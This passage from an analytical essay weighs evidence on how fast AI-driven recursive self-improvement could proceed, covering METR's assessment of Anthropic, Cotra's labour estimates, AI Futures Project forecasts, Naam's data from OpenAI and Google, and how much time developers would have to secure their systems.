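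Economists had meanwhile been asking whether the loop could sustain itself. In July, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new paper in a note for METR, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The paper models how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

Economic reasoning gave reason to expect a smaller acceleration than METR found. METR explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power, so other inputs would have to increase remarkably. The November assessment is evidence that those inputs did increase at Anthropic. It doesn't settle the economists' question of whether the loop sustains itself, because a company can double its pace either way.

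### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased researchers' output by much more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates how much. She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

Models improve through more training compute and better software. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to account for all of the acceleration. If software used to supply half of all progress, it has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If it used to supply two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about AI's part in this.

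Better software takes both labour and experiments, and Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally (w = 0.5 in the formula above). The speed of software research then grows with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the number of human researchers doesn't grow any faster to compensate. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic now needs about ten times the labour to keep up its pace, which she compares to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

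Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure in informal polls on the company's chat system, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, Infobae reports, so the agreement adds little support. People answered with little thought, and faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster company.

Kwa (2026) estimated a lower bound on how much coding agents have increased researchers' output. The estimate started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Coding is only part of research, so research output need not have grown as much. But assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree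 with him, and the assumption about the code is hard to check because AI can easily write more code than a task needs.

Cotra's tenfold figure depends on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If labour mattered less (w = 0.3), doubling the pace of software research would take about ten times the labour, and tripling it would take about 39 times. AI that still works mainly as an assistant seems unlikely to provide gains that large. Either experiments are a weaker constraint than w = 0.3 implies, or factors other than AI explain more of the acceleration than METR thinks.

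Cotra then considers what happens if the acceleration compounds. Better AI would speed up researchers further, and they would produce the next improvement sooner. She calculates that this would lead to superintelligence within a year, though she calls the extrapolation naive. The result depends on L^w staying above d for the whole year. METR found no bottlenecks, which makes this more plausible, but it looked only 12 months ahead and had little confidence in that finding.

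Cotra also thinks Anthropic has already reached what its Responsible Scaling Policy calls dramatic acceleration. The policy, which sets out the safeguards Anthropic requires as its models improve, defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with the speedup plausibly due to AI. That week, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

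### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project has published some of the few forecasts of how long the takeoff itself will last. In its main scenario, which Gan used, AI takes about 18 months to get from the Automated Coder to outperforming top human experts. Its median forecasts ranged from 9 to 18 months.

The forecasts behind these medians are very uncertain. Their 90th percentiles ranged from 3.6 to 15.5 years, so even people known for expecting a fast takeoff saw at least a one-in-ten chance that it would last more than 3.6 years. The forecasters would not be very surprised if a developer had as little as 9 months or as much as 9 years for hardening.

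In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the project's forecasts on 10 November in response to METR. They calculate that AI alone now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. (If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the change, 2^0.8 gives about the same number.) That speedup is five months ahead of AI 2027, the project's fast-takeoff scenario.

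The figure surprised them. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November was below 4 per cent even in the most aggressive version of their model. That version used the assumptions of Daniel Kokotajlo, who had thought there was a 50 per cent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. They use "superhuman AI researcher" to mean, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. All of them now think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

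They used several methods, most of which extend a recent trend in a straight line or at a constant rate of growth:

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI can do | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of their extra output | Mid-2028 |
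| Keep only runs of the full model in which AI speeds progress up 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The methods' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely on much of the same data from one company. The first three also leave out further acceleration from automation, so they provide almost no evidence about takeoff speed. The full model includes that acceleration, but it had just made a large error. When the forecasters also required its runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the model gave later dates, because typical runs that match only the November figure grow faster than that.

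The update changed the expected dates much more than the expected length of the takeoff. Lifland and colleagues put the probability of AI that outperforms top experts before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. If the Automated Coder hadn't yet arrived on 10 November, takeoff would last less than 14 months in the cases where such AI arrives before 2028. That is shorter than the 18 months of the main scenario, but well within the earlier range of medians. An organisation that had planned to begin hardening in 2028 would have to change its plans completely, even though the takeoff might be no shorter than previously forecast.

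Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any such errors would overturn their main conclusions. They call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

### Christiano's call for a pause

Paul Christiano, who wrote the classic case for a slow takeoff, called in November for a pause in AI development until alignment and security are better. In his 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that somebody will build AI that is mediocre at improving itself before anyone builds AI that is very good at it, so progress should speed up gradually.

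Events in 2026 look more like that gradual process than a jump. AI was a useful research assistant well before it could run a research programme alone, and its effect on progress seems to have grown over months. But a smooth takeoff can also be fast, and one that is slow by Christiano's economic definition may still not give developers enough time to secure their systems.

His call for a pause shows that someone can expect smooth progress and still think normal development won't leave enough time for security. It isn't a forecast of how long takeoff will last. Even if takeoff were likely to take three years, a person could support a pause because alignment and security are far behind.

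### Tasks inside OpenAI and Google

Naam thinks the forecasts of a fast takeoff rely too heavily on tests. His main evidence in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (22 November) is data that OpenAI and Google published about real work inside their companies. OpenAI's figures cover several months and Google's cover one period.

The measure is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that AI completes successfully 80 per cent of the time. For real research tasks, it is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on test scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original AI 2027 scenario is off by a factor of more than 100.

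Part of this gap comes from whose time the researchers counted. METR's tests use the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applied, the gaps would shrink to about 3.3 and 4.1. Naam points out that this difference can't explain the whole gap.

A gap of this kind would mainly delay the takeoff, without necessarily slowing it. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if task length doubled every four months, task length on real work would take about 20 months to reach the level now measured on the tests.

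Naam's evidence about growth is more directly relevant to takeoff speed. Between June and October, the length of tasks AI could complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly than AI 2027 or the trend in METR's tests would predict. If that continues, AI will take far longer to automate research than the forecasters expect. But the evidence covers only a few months at one company. Employees may also give AI harder and vaguer work as it improves, which would keep its success rate down even if it was becoming much more useful.

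The data from OpenAI and the assessment of Anthropic could both be right. A researcher who gives AI hundreds of 15-minute tasks a day can work much faster even though the AI can't run a project. This fits METR's finding that AI at Anthropic works mainly as an assistant. The disagreement is about further speedup. To speed up researchers by another factor of ten, AI probably has to take over longer tasks, because people can only check and combine so many short ones.

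Naam also disputes the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. He thinks much of it came from catching up with the leading models, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, although their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. Of these inputs, METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, so METR's and Naam's accounts conflict less than they seem to. They are hard to reconcile in detail while Anthropic withholds most of METR's evidence on causes. Naam criticises the company for withholding it and gives Anthropic's data relatively little weight as a result, so his case is strongest for the companies where METR did no comparable assessment.

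In September, before METR's findings, Naam had estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. With a loop that weak, AI would add to progress without setting off an explosion. If, for example, each gain led to a further gain one-fifth as large, an initial improvement of 10 per cent would lead to another 2 per cent, then 0.4 per cent and so on, for a total of 12.5 per cent.

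Naam still expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with other technologies, and he says he could be wrong. METR's assessment is a reason to take that possibility seriously, because an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times is hard to reconcile with very weak feedback unless most of the speed-up came from a one-time change in how people work.

### Experiments that can't be hurried

Even if AI could do every researcher's job instantly, some steps in AI research would still take time. A large training run can last weeks, and researchers can't learn everything about a new method until the run ends.

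Suppose, using invented figures, that a new generation of AI takes six months to build, and that two of those months go to a final training run and tests that nobody can shorten. Unlimited research labour would still leave two months per generation, so progress would be at most three times as fast, and five generations would take at least ten months.

That would rule out a takeoff of days or weeks, but ten months is still less than the 11 months of hardening in the earlier example. Delays in research protect developers' ability to secure their systems only if those delays are long compared with delays in hardening. They may not be, since hardening also involves outside testing and customer trials, which take time that AI can't remove.

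AI researchers could avoid some of these delays by running smaller experiments, stopping bad ones sooner or improving a model without training a new one from scratch. A laboratory with good research taste also needs fewer experiments, because it chooses them well. Physical experiments are harder to avoid, but AI can get better at programming and persuasion without them.

### Limits on computing power

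Chips limit the loop in a similar way. Cotra's calculation assumes that extra labour always speeds up research, though by less and less. With 100 times the labour and the same chips, research would be ten times as fast, and with 10,000 times the labour it would be 100 times as fast. But there may be a ceiling. If each promising idea needs a test that occupies thousands of chips for a week, extra labour will eventually stop helping because researchers will have to wait for results.

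The history of training gives another reason to expect a slowdown. Early in 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* noted that the length of tasks AI could complete in METR's tests was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing power. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. A company can increase its spending on this very quickly while the amounts are small, but once that spending is a large part of the budget, it can't grow much faster than the budget does.

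The post nevertheless gave a median of three years until artificial general intelligence, which again shows that timelines can be short even when the pace is slowing.

METR's assessment counts against a slowdown at Anthropic in 2026, since progress there sped up without faster growth in training compute. But it doesn't rule out chips becoming the main constraint later. AI might speed up research until it has used up the software improvements that existing chips allow, after which progress would depend on how fast companies could build data centres. Takeoff would then be fast at first and slow later. The slow phase would help developers harden their systems only if AI wasn't already far superhuman when that phase began.

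### Takeoff lengths and time for hardening

The evidence gives little support to a takeoff of days or weeks. AI still works mainly as an assistant at Anthropic, and training runs take time even in an accelerating loop. But developers can no longer safely assume they will have many years. If METR is right about how much of the acceleration comes from AI, a takeoff of roughly 9 to 18 months is plausible. If the growth Naam sees in real work is a better guide, several years seems more likely.

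The table below compares these views with the earlier worked example, in which hardening takes 11 months, or 22 if developers must repeat part of it for five model generations. That example assumes tenfold help from AI, which happens to match Cotra's estimate for labour at Anthropic, but her figure covers capabilities research, and nobody has measured a similar gain in hardening. Her extrapolation and the November update count from November 2026, while the other AI Futures figures count from the arrival of the Automated Coder.

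| View | Takeoff length it implies | Time left after 11 months of hardening | Time left after 22 months of hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, shortest median | 9 months | None | None |
| Cotra, if acceleration compounds | Less than 12 months | Less than 1 month | None |
| Lifland and colleagues, if AI outperforms top experts before 2028 | Less than 14 months | Less than 3 months | None |
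| AI Futures Project, main scenario | 18 months | 7 months | None |
| AI Futures Project, 90th percentiles | 43 to 186 months | 32 to 175 months | 21 to 164 months |
| Naam | No figure, but probably more than a year | Depends on the length; 25 months if takeoff lasts 36 | Depends on the length; 14 months if takeoff lasts 36 |
| Christiano | No figure; he wants a pause until security is better | Depends on the pause | Depends on the pause |
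| Forecasting Research Institute's median expert | None, because 2050 is a date | Unknown | Unknown |
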